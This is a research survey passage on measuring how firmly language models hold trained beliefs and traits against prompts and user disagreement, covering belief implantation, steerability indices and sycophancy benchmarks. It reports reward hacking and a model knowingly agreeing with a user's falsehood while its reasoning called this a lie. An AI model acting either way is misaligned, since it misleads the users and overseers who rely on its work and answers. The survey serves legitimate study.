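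These tests used open questions, multiple-choice questions and the comparison of two worlds, but did not repeat the distrust instruction or the debate for each number of documents. The results therefore show how much training it takes to instill a belief, but not whether more training makes the belief harder to argue away once the answers to direct questions have stopped changing.

The number of documents is also an incomplete measure of training. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps, belief in the more plausible facts hardly changed, but belief in egregious ones fell. For an egregious fact about software comments, belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

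Variety had a different effect. More varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect reasoning. The researchers tested this by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. The least varied documents were simple paraphrases of the original description. Two models could therefore give the same direct answers after the same amount of training but differ in how widely they apply the belief.

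The model's prior knowledge also mattered. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. To see why, suppose that training adds 10 to the log odds of every false fact. A fact that started at −12 ends at −2, so the model still usually rejects it, while one that started at −4 ends at +6, so the model would still favor it after a challenge that lowers the log odds by 5.

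A belief's robustness to argument may also be a poor predictor of how it affects later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in other ways, but earlier work found that a training prompt describing the hacks as acceptable can prevent the wider bad behavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior.

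The resulting model expressed this view more often than the original on every test, including a distrust instruction, self-critique and debate adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The researchers then trained it on coding problems with exploitable tests. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without reading the documents. A prompt during training, however, kept scores close to those of models that never hacked.

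Jose and Stastny argue that the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between reward hacking and misbehavior. When the researchers used documents to create a new association between hacking and particular ethical positions, models that learned to hack did adopt those positions. The model had appeared to accept the intended view in both cases, and the behavioral tests did not show that only the new association would affect what it learned next.

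## Changing a model's traits with statements in the system prompt

Slocum and colleagues challenged trained beliefs with instructions of a few fixed strengths, but plotting a curve requires an instruction that can grow in steps. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) built one by adding more and more short statements to the system prompt. The researchers, at IBM, wanted to know whether prompting alone could make one model represent people with different values. Their method also shows how far a given amount of instruction moves a trait from where training left it, although they weren't trying to measure how deeply training had instilled the trait.

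### The steerability index

Miehling and colleagues chose 32 traits, including agreeableness, risk-seeking and several political and ethical views, and took their statements from the same Anthropic collection that Bigelow and colleagues used. The system prompt begins "You abide by the following principles:" and continues with k statements, drawn at random from a pool of 100 for each direction of the trait. One statement for lowering agreeableness is "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations and arguments with others". The steering budget, k, is the context dose in this experiment.

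The experimenters then show the model a different statement about the same trait and ask whether it is something the model would say. They count "yes" or "no" as the answer, whichever has the higher probability. As in Bigelow and colleagues' test, half of the statements fit the trait and half oppose it. The score is the share of answers that are consistent with the trait. A 51% probability of "yes" counts the same as a 99% probability, so the curve shows how many answers have flipped but not how close the others are to flipping.

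The score with no statements in the prompt is the base profile. Strictly speaking, a profile is a probability distribution around the score, which allows for the limited number of questions, and the distance between two profiles is how far the probability has to move, on average, to turn one into the other. The steerability index compares three such distances. For the upward direction,

index = (distance from base profile to top − distance from steered profile to top) / distance from bottom to top,

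where the top and bottom are the profiles of a model that answers every question for or against the trait. The downward index measures the first two distances from the bottom instead.

If we simplify the top and bottom to 1 and 0, the distances become ordinary differences. Suppose a trait starts at 0.6 and statements in its favor raise it to 0.8. Its distance from the top falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the upward index is (0.4 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.2. If statements against it lower it from 0.6 to 0.5, the downward index is (0.6 − 0.5) / 1 = 0.1. A negative index means the trait moved the wrong way.

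The upward and downward indices need separate reports because combining them loses information. Their average, 0.15, matches neither index. Their sum, 0.3, is the distance between the two steered scores, 0.5 and 0.8, so it doesn't depend on the starting score. A trait that started at 0.5, rose to 0.8 and couldn't be lowered would have the same sum. If training raised a trait, only the downward index matters for measuring reversal, because it shows how well statements can undo the increase. The upward index shows how much further they can raise the trait.

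### Skewed baselines and unequal directions

Miehling and colleagues tested six models: the 8B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two of IBM's Granite models, and Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and medium. All are old and small by current standards, so the pattern of results is more useful than the individual scores.

Many traits started near one end of the scale. Llama 3 8B scored 0.98 for agreeableness, 0.99 for interest in science and 0.27 for psychopathy. A single statement in the system prompt also tended to lower traits more than it raised them. On average, it raised Llama 3 8B's personality trait scores by 0.20 and lowered them by 0.66. Miehling and colleagues conclude that the skewed baselines and this asymmetry limit how far prompts can steer the models.

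The two problems are hard to separate with this index. It subtracts the starting score to correct for the baseline, but then divides by the full range instead of by the room left in the direction of steering. A trait that starts at 0.98 can't score more than 0.02 upward, however readily the model follows instructions. The table below shows a rough calculation of how much of the available room one statement used, for the four models with complete published averages.

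| Model | Average baseline | Shift up | Share of room above | Shift down | Share of room below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 88% | 0.56 | 75% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.75 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.31 | 41% |
| Granite 13B | 0.72 | 0.12 | 43% | 0.15 | 21% |
| Granite 7B | 0.68 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.16 | 24% |

The shares are approximate because the baselines average all 32 traits, while the shifts average four groups of traits. Still, the asymmetry disappears in Phi-3 mini, reverses in Llama 3 8B and Granite 13B, and remains only in Granite 7B. Much of the asymmetry may reflect the limited room for scores to rise above the baselines.

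Dividing by the available room makes the result very sensitive to single answers when a score is near the ceiling. With 50 test questions, a trait at 0.98 has room for only one more answer, so one flipped question changes the result from 0% to 100%. Log odds avoid the fixed ceiling, but they can give similar values to shifts with very different index values. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about 1.0 to the log odds, and going from 0.97 to 0.99 adds about 1.1, though the index is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

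### How much the first statement does

More statements generally moved a trait further, but not always. With Phi-3 medium in particular, adding statements sometimes moved the trait back. Miehling and colleagues point out that a long list of statements resembles a known attack that fills the prompt with examples of bad behavior, so a defense against that attack might also make a model resist the list.

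The curves of the more advanced models rose higher and flattened sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models infer the intended character from the first one or two statements, which makes the rest redundant. Free-text answers from Llama 3 8B fit this explanation. When asked whether it often starts arguments, the model replied that it was a digital assistant without personal interactions. With one statement in the prompt about ignoring other people's needs, it replied that it loved to stir the pot. A second and third statement changed its tone but not its answer.

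In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models, with one statement and with five. They report the sum of the two indices, which reaches 1 if the statements can move a trait to both extremes.

| Model | One statement | Five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.91 |
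| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The first statement produces most of the change in every model, so the number of statements is only a coarse measure of disposition strength, as the number of examples was for Llama 3.1 70B.

A trait that doesn't change at all isn't necessarily strong, because a model that can't answer the questionnaire properly will seem immovable whatever its dispositions are. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used persona prompts with a Norwegian questionnaire about moral values. The prompts strongly shifted the answers of three models that had passed attention checks, but didn't shift those of the models that had failed them.

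### Trained characters under instructions to drop them

The traits in these experiments came from each developer's training, which the experimenters didn't control. *Open Character Training* tests instructions against characters that the researchers trained themselves. They gave three small models 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a malicious one. They first trained each model to favor a larger model's in-character answers over its own ordinary ones, then trained it on 12,000 texts it had generated by reflecting on its character or talking to a copy of itself.

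To test the personas, the researchers added one of eight instructions to each of 500 user prompts. The instructions included "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." and a request to answer in a neutral tone. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. High accuracy meant that the personas were still recognizable despite the instructions.

Characters set only by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Characters produced by activation steering held up better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Trained characters held up best on average, and those trained in both stages held up better than those trained only in the first.

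This is good evidence that training can make a character harder to remove than a prompt does, but it doesn't place the characters on a scale of strength, because the researchers averaged the results over eight instructions that ask for different things. One tells the model to respond "in a way that feels most like you". If training has made sarcasm the model's normal manner, a sarcastic answer obeys that instruction and shows that the character has become the default. Another asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A sarcastic answer probably disobeys that instruction, which shows that the character resists an order to change. Separate scores for each instruction would distinguish these two results.

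A second test used contrary context instead of an instruction. The original model answered a question in its ordinary style, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. In all three models, the classifier's accuracy score was higher after both stages of training. This score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
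|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The character resisted better after the second stage, which added about 8 million tokens to the first stage's 6 million. But the second stage also used a different kind of text and a different training method, and either could have mattered more than the amount of training.

### Prompts that reproduce the effect of training

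Another way to compare training and instructions on one scale is to measure how much prompt text has the same effect as a given amount of training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the data for this comparison in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one belief about the speaker, such as that the speaker is incapable or worthless, or one of the opposite beliefs.

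The researchers gave the models a questionnaire with six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%. The belief also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions of a model could answer, the version with the "incapable" belief gave "I don't know" roughly three to six times the probability that the "capable" version did.

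The researchers then tried to produce the same effects in untrained models by prompting them with a one-sentence statement of the belief, a description of 58 to 84 words, or the description followed by examples from the training data. They compared prompting with training across four tasks and four models, and counted the effect as reproduced in 14 of the 16 cases. The table shows five of these cases. Each number is the difference, in percentage points, between a model with the negative belief and one with its positive counterpart.

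| Task and model | Training | One sentence | Description | Description and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stating a need, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Answering "I don't know", Qwen3 8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Answering "I don't know", Qwen3.5 9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Stopping after negative feedback, Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 33.0 |
| Giving up on hard problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 33.5 | 30.3 | 18.2 |

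In 9 of the 16 cases, one sentence had at least as large an effect as training on hundreds of examples. The sentence's effect ranged from about a seventh of the effect of training to more than three times as much, depending on the model and the task, so a single case can't show how the two compare in general. For example, the sentence had a larger effect than training on how readily Llama gives up on hard problems, but a smaller effect on Qwen3's "I don't know" answers.

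Longer prompts didn't reliably have stronger effects. The effect grew from the sentence to the description and again with the examples in only 3 of the 16 cases, and it shrank at both steps in 5. The examples alternated between mild and severe situations, so the mild ones may have made the belief seem less extreme than it did in the sentence alone.

A prompt and training may work differently even when their effects are the same size. Wu and colleagues checked whether the models were only favoring replies that resembled the text they had seen. After they controlled for this resemblance, training still shifted replies toward the specific belief, but the persona description no longer produced a measurable shift. Effects of the same size can also differ in how well they resist reversal, as they did for Slocum and colleagues' prompted and trained facts.

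Wu and colleagues trained their models with a system prompt that told the model it was an ordinary person talking to a counselor. When they removed this prompt or replaced it with "You are a helpful assistant," the shift toward the trained belief fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. Neither change contradicts the belief, so this loss comes from the change of setting. They didn't test their models against contrary evidence. An experiment with contrary instructions would have to subtract this loss before attributing the rest of the drop to what the instructions say.

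How easily a prompt produces a trait is also a poor predictor of how easily training does. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), four models all readily took on a cautious character when a prompt described it, but training instilled it much more easily in the Gemma models than in the Qwen models. A prompt equivalent measured in one family may therefore be wrong for the other.

### Whether instruction strength has a unit

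The number of statements is the easiest part of an instruction to count, but it is an imprecise measure of the instruction's strength. Drawing statements at random evens out the differences between statements about one trait, but not the differences between traits. Five statements about narcissism may influence a model less than five about agreeableness if they carry the weak signal that Bigelow and colleagues suspected. Statements about one trait also overlap, so the fifth usually adds less than the first.

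Emphasis is harder to measure. "You must always be cautious" sounds stronger than "Be cautious", but we can't tell from the wording how much stronger. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses "strongly", "deeply", "highly" and "extremely" in its persona prompts as alternative wordings rather than steps on a scale.

Stronger wording may not have stronger effects. Dong and colleagues wrote the same formatting instructions in five ways for Qwen 2.5 7B. The model followed 63.8% of them when they appeared as a plain list, 62.6% in a version with added emphasis and 56.8% when they were written out as sentences, so layout mattered more than emphasis. Training hadn't opposed these instructions, and emphasis could still matter more against a trained trait. Wording also affects personas. In *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark of long decision tasks,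 rewording a persona description without changing its meaning detectably changed the models' actions in 20 of 24 comparisons, though switching to another persona generally changed them more.

Statements in the system prompt can be ordered by how specific they are, from a label such as "libertarian" to a paragraph of principles. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compares these two levels for political personas. The paragraph adds particular views that the label leaves open, so if it has a larger effect, that may be because some of the test questions cover those views.

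An experimenter can rank levels of authority, as Slocum and colleagues did by giving a model the same description from different sources. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the levels are, and the order might differ for another model. The same problem arises when ranking the stated confidence of a user who disagrees with the model.

If the instructions are only ranked from mildest to strongest, an experimenter can record the mildest one that reverses a trait. If one trait reverses at the second level and another at the fourth, the second trait is more resistant to that series of instructions. This doesn't mean it is twice as resistant, and an average of the levels over many traits would have no clear meaning.

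Dong and colleagues offer a numerical alternative, which they call system prompt strength, or α. At each step, they compute the model's scores for the next token twice, once with a default system prompt and once with the new one, and exaggerate the difference. For a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question, this amounts to

log odds = log odds with the default prompt + (1 + α) × shift caused by the new prompt.

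At α = 0, the new prompt has its normal effect. Suppose the default log odds are −6 and the prompt adds 2, leaving them at −4. At α = 2, the prompt adds 6 and the model reaches even odds. If a differently worded prompt normally adds 3, the model reaches even odds at α = 1. Each unit of α therefore adds the same amount to the log odds, but that amount is the normal effect of one particular prompt on one particular model.

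As expected, behaviors that conflict with a model's training needed higher values of α. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to act as a student who is bad at math, it still solved 91% of the problems. Raising α to 2 reduced that to 11%. But its accuracy when told to act as a good student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so part of the change was damage to its abilities. In the steerability test, one statement at α = 2 moved all five models less than five statements at normal strength.

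An experimenter could instead calibrate instructions by their effects, labeling each one with how far it shifts the log odds of a neutral habit, such as using British spelling. The experimenter would then have to check that the instructions keep the same relative strength when they oppose a trained trait, because otherwise the labels would not be useful.

An experimenter could also measure a trait's strength without counting units of context, by testing the trait against a fixed set of contrary system prompts and reporting the share that reverse it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which aims to make a persona hard to bring out even on request, similarly defines the request as a set of system prompts that describe the persona. Reporting a share resembles Manley and Wasserman's proposal that a more fragile thing breaks in more situations. The share would depend on the experimenter's choice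 of prompts, so a trait that withstood 80% of one set could fail against most of another.

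## Counting the turns of user disagreement before a model gives way

The number of turns in an argument between a user and a model is easier to measure than the strength of an instruction. Slocum and colleagues' debates over implanted facts always ran for four turns, but an experimenter can let the user keep disagreeing and record the turn at which the model gives way. Several benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, work roughly like this. Their designers wanted to measure how reliable models are under pressure, not how deeply training had instilled a particular belief.

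### Five turns of scripted disagreement

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 conversations of three kinds. Each conversation has five user messages.

| Kind | Number | What the model should do | What the user does in turns 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 100 | Defend a position that the prompt assigns to it | Repeats the same sentence of disagreement, without giving reasons |
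| Stereotypes | 200 | Challenge a stereotype implied by the question | Cites personal experience, then other people's, then a source such as a news article, then suggests the trait is innate |
| False presuppositions | 200 | Correct a false assumption in the question | Expresses uncertainty, repeats the claim more confidently, offers an anecdote, then expresses disbelief |

GPT-4o judges whether each reply still holds the expected position. For one model, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on 98% of a sample of debates, 86% of the stereotype conversations and 81% of the conversations with false presuppositions.

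The main measure, Turn of Flip, is the average turn at which a model first abandons its position. Under the published formula, a flip in the first reply should score 1, but some averages are below 1. The scores therefore seem to be the number of turns the model kept its position, from 0 to 5. A second measure, Number of Flips, is how often the model changes sides.

| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False presuppositions |
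|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 3.25 | 2.36 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.73 | 2.92 |

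Larger models generally withstood more turns of disagreement than smaller ones from the same family. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason before answering, also generally withstood more turns than ordinary chat models from the same companies.

Instruction tuning had a less consistent effect. In the stereotype conversations, the pretrained Qwen and Llama models held out longer than their instruction-tuned versions (1.77 turns against 1.32 for Qwen 72B), but Gemma's turn count doubled with tuning, from 1.17 to 2.36. The results for false presuppositions showed no clear pattern. In the debates, the pretrained models tended to repeat the same output, so Hong and colleagues compared only how often a model kept its position after the first disagreement. With tuning, this rate fell from 94% to 45% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 89% to 100% for Qwen 72B. Instruction tuning may teach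 a model both to reject stereotypes and to please users, in which case the turn count reflects the balance between the two.

A model that changes sides once may later change back. Qwen 2.5 7B changed sides an average of 2.63 times per debate, out of a possible four, so it must often have returned to its original position.

### Twenty-five turns with a user who adapts

SYCON-Bench's user follows the same script whatever the model replies. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the script with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, which plays a user who is sure of a false belief. It reads each reply and writes a one-sentence challenge, using one of 23 kinds of fallacious argument or simple disagreement. It can't concede and must introduce a new argument each time. The conversation ends when the model under test gives way or after 25 turns.

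The tests cover 100 false presuppositions and 100 stereotypes, from the same datasets that Hong and colleagues used. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, scores from 0 to 4 how firmly each reply holds the correct position. A score of 0 is a collapse, which requires the model to assert the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Under this strict criterion, one model did not collapse when it told a traveler not to believe that everyone in a country was out to get them, but to act as if it were true. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 replies.

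The table gives the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5, 10 and 25 for the four commercial models.

| Model | False presuppositions: 5 | 10 | 25 | Stereotypes: 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

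A five-turn test would have missed a lot. On false presuppositions, Gemini and DeepSeek look equally resistant at turn 5, but by turn 10 Gemini has collapsed in 93% of conversations and DeepSeek in 76%. On stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed within five turns and Claude did so 9% of the time, yet by turn 25 their rates were almost the same. (Claude's results may be biased, since the same model played the user and judged the replies.)

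Extrapolating from five turns wouldn't have worked either. If Claude had kept collapsing on false presuppositions at a rate of 42% of the surviving conversations every five turns, 93% would have collapsed by turn 25, but only 74% did. The rate fell to 34% of the survivors in turns 6 to 10, 21% in turns 11 to 15, and 7% after that. Perhaps the questions that Claude knew least well had already dropped out. Its own earlier replies may also have helped it hold its position, or the simulated user may have run out of good arguments.

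A rising collapse rate doesn't by itself show that pressure builds up over a conversation. If a model had a 5% chance of slipping at every turn, regardless of what came before, half of its conversations would contain a slip by turn 14. A dose-response curve would instead show the chance of a wrong answer at each turn, which in this example is still 5% at turn 14. SPINE stops at the first collapse, so it doesn't measure whether the model would have recovered.

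SPINE also counts a conversation as a collapse at turn 1 if the first reply doesn't state the correct position. Tang and colleagues attribute these failures to ignorance. They occurred for 2% to 8% of the false presuppositions with the commercial models, but 37% with the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, one of three small open models in the study. That model's collapse rate by turn 5 was 57%, or about 32% excluding those cases. Some of these failures may not be due to ignorance, however. When Hong and colleagues asked models directly about false presuppositions they had failed to correct, the models recognized 51% to 75% of them as false.

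Turns are also a less uniform unit than they seem. Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek on the same 100 false presuppositions but changed the simulated user.

| Simulated user | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| SYCON-Bench's fixed script | 20% | Script ends at turn 5 |
| Adaptive, limited to SYCON-Bench's four strategies | 33% | 81% |
| Adaptive, all tactics, played by a weaker model | 46% | 75% |
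| Adaptive, all tactics | 50% | 92% |

Five turns with one user can therefore have more than twice the effect of five turns with another. The type of argument may matter too. The judge's score fell after 44% of emotional appeals but only 20% of fallacious logical arguments. But the simulated user chose when to use each, so it may have used emotional appeals more often when the model was already close to giving way. Because the user adapts to the model's replies, two models with the same turn count have received different text, and a more resistant model may prompt different arguments.

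### Conversations that never flip

However long the test is, some conversations end with the model still holding its position. Suppose five conversations last up to five turns each. The model gives way in three of them, at turns 1, 2 and 4, and holds its position through all five turns in the other two.

| Turn | Still holding before the turn | Flips | Risk of flipping | Share still holding afterward |
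|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 40% |

The median is turn 4, because the third of five conversations flipped then and the other two must come later. The mean can't be known. It is 3.8 if both remaining conversations would have flipped at turn 6, and 11.4 if they would have flipped at turn 25. If they would never have flipped, there is no finite mean. Leaving out the two unflipped conversations gives 2.3 and recording them as 5 gives 3.4, both below the lowest possible mean of 3.8. With three unflipped conversations instead of two, we would know only that the median is later than turn 5.

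Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, is designed for this kind of data. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine models that had answered academic questions correctly and then faced up to eight challenges. They recorded conversations that were still correct after the eighth as censored. The basic quantity is the risk at each turn among the conversations that have survived so far. If h₁ is the risk at turn 1, h₂ the risk at turn 2, and so on, then

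share still holding after turn t = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

In the example above, this is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.67 × 1, or 40%. Li and colleagues grouped conversations by risk and reported the safest group's median as "7.8+" turns, where the plus sign marks a lower limit.

The sycophancy benchmarks handle conversations in which the model never gives way less carefully. Hong and colleagues' formula has no rule for them, but o3-mini's debate average of 4.97 is possible only if most of them count as about 5. Tang and colleagues report the mean turn at which a model collapses, and they assign the last turn's number to conversations that never collapse. The mean therefore depends heavily on the length of the test. On false presuppositions, the means for the four commercial models range from 4.0 to 4.6 when the test stops at turn 5, and from 6.0 to 14.7 when it stops at turn 25.

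Tang and colleagues' collapse rates also show roughly when half of the conversations had collapsed, which is a better estimate of the threshold.

| Model | False presuppositions: mean | Half collapsed by turn | Stereotypes: mean | Half collapsed by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 5 or earlier | 13.1 | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.8 | 5 or earlier | 15.2 | 16–20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.0 | 6–10 | 21.5 | More than 25 |
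| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.7 | 11–15 | 22.6 | More than 25 |

On stereotypes, means of 21.5 and 22.6 look like measured thresholds, but about 80% of the conversations behind them never collapsed.

### How the wording of one message changes the result

Turn counts treat each message of disagreement as one unit. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (October 2026) tested the effect of a single message. They ran about 760,000 short conversations with eleven commercial models. Each contained a question, the model's answer, one line of disagreement, and a request for a final answer. A control version left out the disagreement, which matters because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on the hardest arithmetic questions.

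Most of the questions asked whether the narrator of a very short story had done something morally wrong. In one set of conversations, the user stated the opposite opinion with one of three levels of confidence. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the rate at which five of the models changed their answers.

| Model | Hesitant user | Fairly confident user | Certain user |
|---|---|---|---|
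| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.2 | 39.8 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.2 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly gave way more with each increase in the user's stated confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, changing its answer more than three times as often for a hesitant user as for a confident one. If an experimenter treated stated confidence as a dose, the response curve would rise for Sonnet 5 and fall for Haiku 4.5.

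The wording also changed which models seemed most sycophantic. Some messages stated the opposite opinion, such as that the action was wrong, and others only disputed the answer, as in "I don't think your answer is right." GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when a fairly confident user stated an opinion, but by only 5 when the user disputed its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the dispute. These figures cover a slightly different set of stories from the table. Huang and Zhang compared the models' rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged −0.01 between opinions and disputes, but was above 0.8 within each kind.

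Rewording the mild dispute changed its effect on Claude Sonnet 5 by 20 points, and the models' rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.61. When the models had to reply yes or no instead of restating their verdict, the correlation between opinions and disputes rose to 0.65. Part of this increase came because the models were generally more likely to answer "no" under pressure.

Some newer models barely respond to one message of disagreement. GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer only twice in 24,000 trials, so a one-message test of this model is almost entirely censored. Results from older models may also be a poor guide. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on classification tasks, averaged over ten models. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, the same challenge added less than 3 points. But the tasks differ,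 and the earlier figure doesn't subtract the changes that models make without disagreement.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic questions, where a change of answer can be a correction, though a flip rate would still count it as giving way. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers much more readily than right ones. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, the gap was 51 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any new work, and in response to the same message it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones, by about 17 points.

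### Empty pressure and good reasons

In *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues raise a similar objection to counting turns. A model that never changes its mind gets the best possible score, whether it is resisting empty pressure or ignoring good reasons. To distinguish the two, they score each conversation against separate rules. One requires the model to keep a well-supported position when the user offers only insistence, distress or status. Another requires it to change its position when the user gives relevant new evidence or reasoning.

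In the main example, a team lead claims that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model says that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead replies "I need you to take my side," the model should keep its position. If the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to delaying the work on purpose, the model should change its position. A Turn of Flip score would count a change of position as a failure in either case.

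Pulipaka and colleagues applied SYCON-Bench's scoring to 55 conversations in which the user supplies valid new evidence. The scoring recorded a flip in 25. The FIGS judge found no fault with the model in 14 of those, and in the other 11 it found faults unrelated to the change of position. It also found faults in 9 conversations without a flip, where the model had steadily accommodated the user.

They then tested eight models on simulated conversations with five user messages each. On average, the models gave in to empty pressure in 33% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy. A system prompt telling them to prioritize accuracy cut this to 5%. No model ever broke the rule about accepting good evidence, with or without that prompt, so at least in these conversations, the extra resistance didn't come from rejecting good evidence. But because every model passed, this test can't rank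 them by how open they are to evidence, and harder cases might reveal differences.

The distinction matters for measuring dispositions because an experimenter may want to know how well a disposition resists good evidence. Someone who has trained a model on a false fact could count the turns until it gives way to a user who merely insists, and then count them again with a user who offers sound evidence. A model whose belief survives only the insistence may just be good at ignoring pressure, so a belief that also survives the evidence is a more informative result about the belief itself. FIGS scores whole conversations from 1 to 4, so it doesn't provide these turn counts.

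### Strength of a belief or deference to users

A model may give way early because it holds a particular belief weakly or because it tends to defer to users about everything. In the straight-line formula, the strength of the belief sets the starting log odds, and deference affects how much each turn of disagreement adds. The invented numbers below show how these two causes can be confused.

| Model | Starting log odds of giving up the belief | Added per turn | Turns to even odds | Turns to even odds on a comparison belief that starts at −4 |
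|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| B | −6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Both models hold the belief equally strongly, but A takes four times as many turns to give way because it defers less. The comparison belief shows this, since in each model the main belief lasts 1.5 times as long as the comparison belief, which matches the 6-to-4 ratio of the beliefs' starting log odds.

Several results suggest that deference explains much of what these benchmarks measure. Hong and colleagues assign the model a position in their debates, so there may be no trained belief to measure. A prompt telling the model to reason as a person named Andrew raised Qwen 2.5 7B's debate score from 0.83 to 4.02 turns, although it gave no information about the topics. The accuracy prompt in FIGS likewise increased resistance across many subjects.

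The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Tang and colleagues examined it for the four models that made it available, and found that when the models gave way, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek gave the correct explanation, that the sensors detect metal, until turn 12, then agreed with the user. Its reasoning described the agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the note never appeared in the reply. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches its answer, but these cases look much more like deference than a change of belief.

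Other results depend on which belief is challenged. With the same simulated user, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way on 74% of false presuppositions but only 21% of stereotypes. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes models for endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches them to defend ordinary facts. If so, the turn count measured a trained disposition, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

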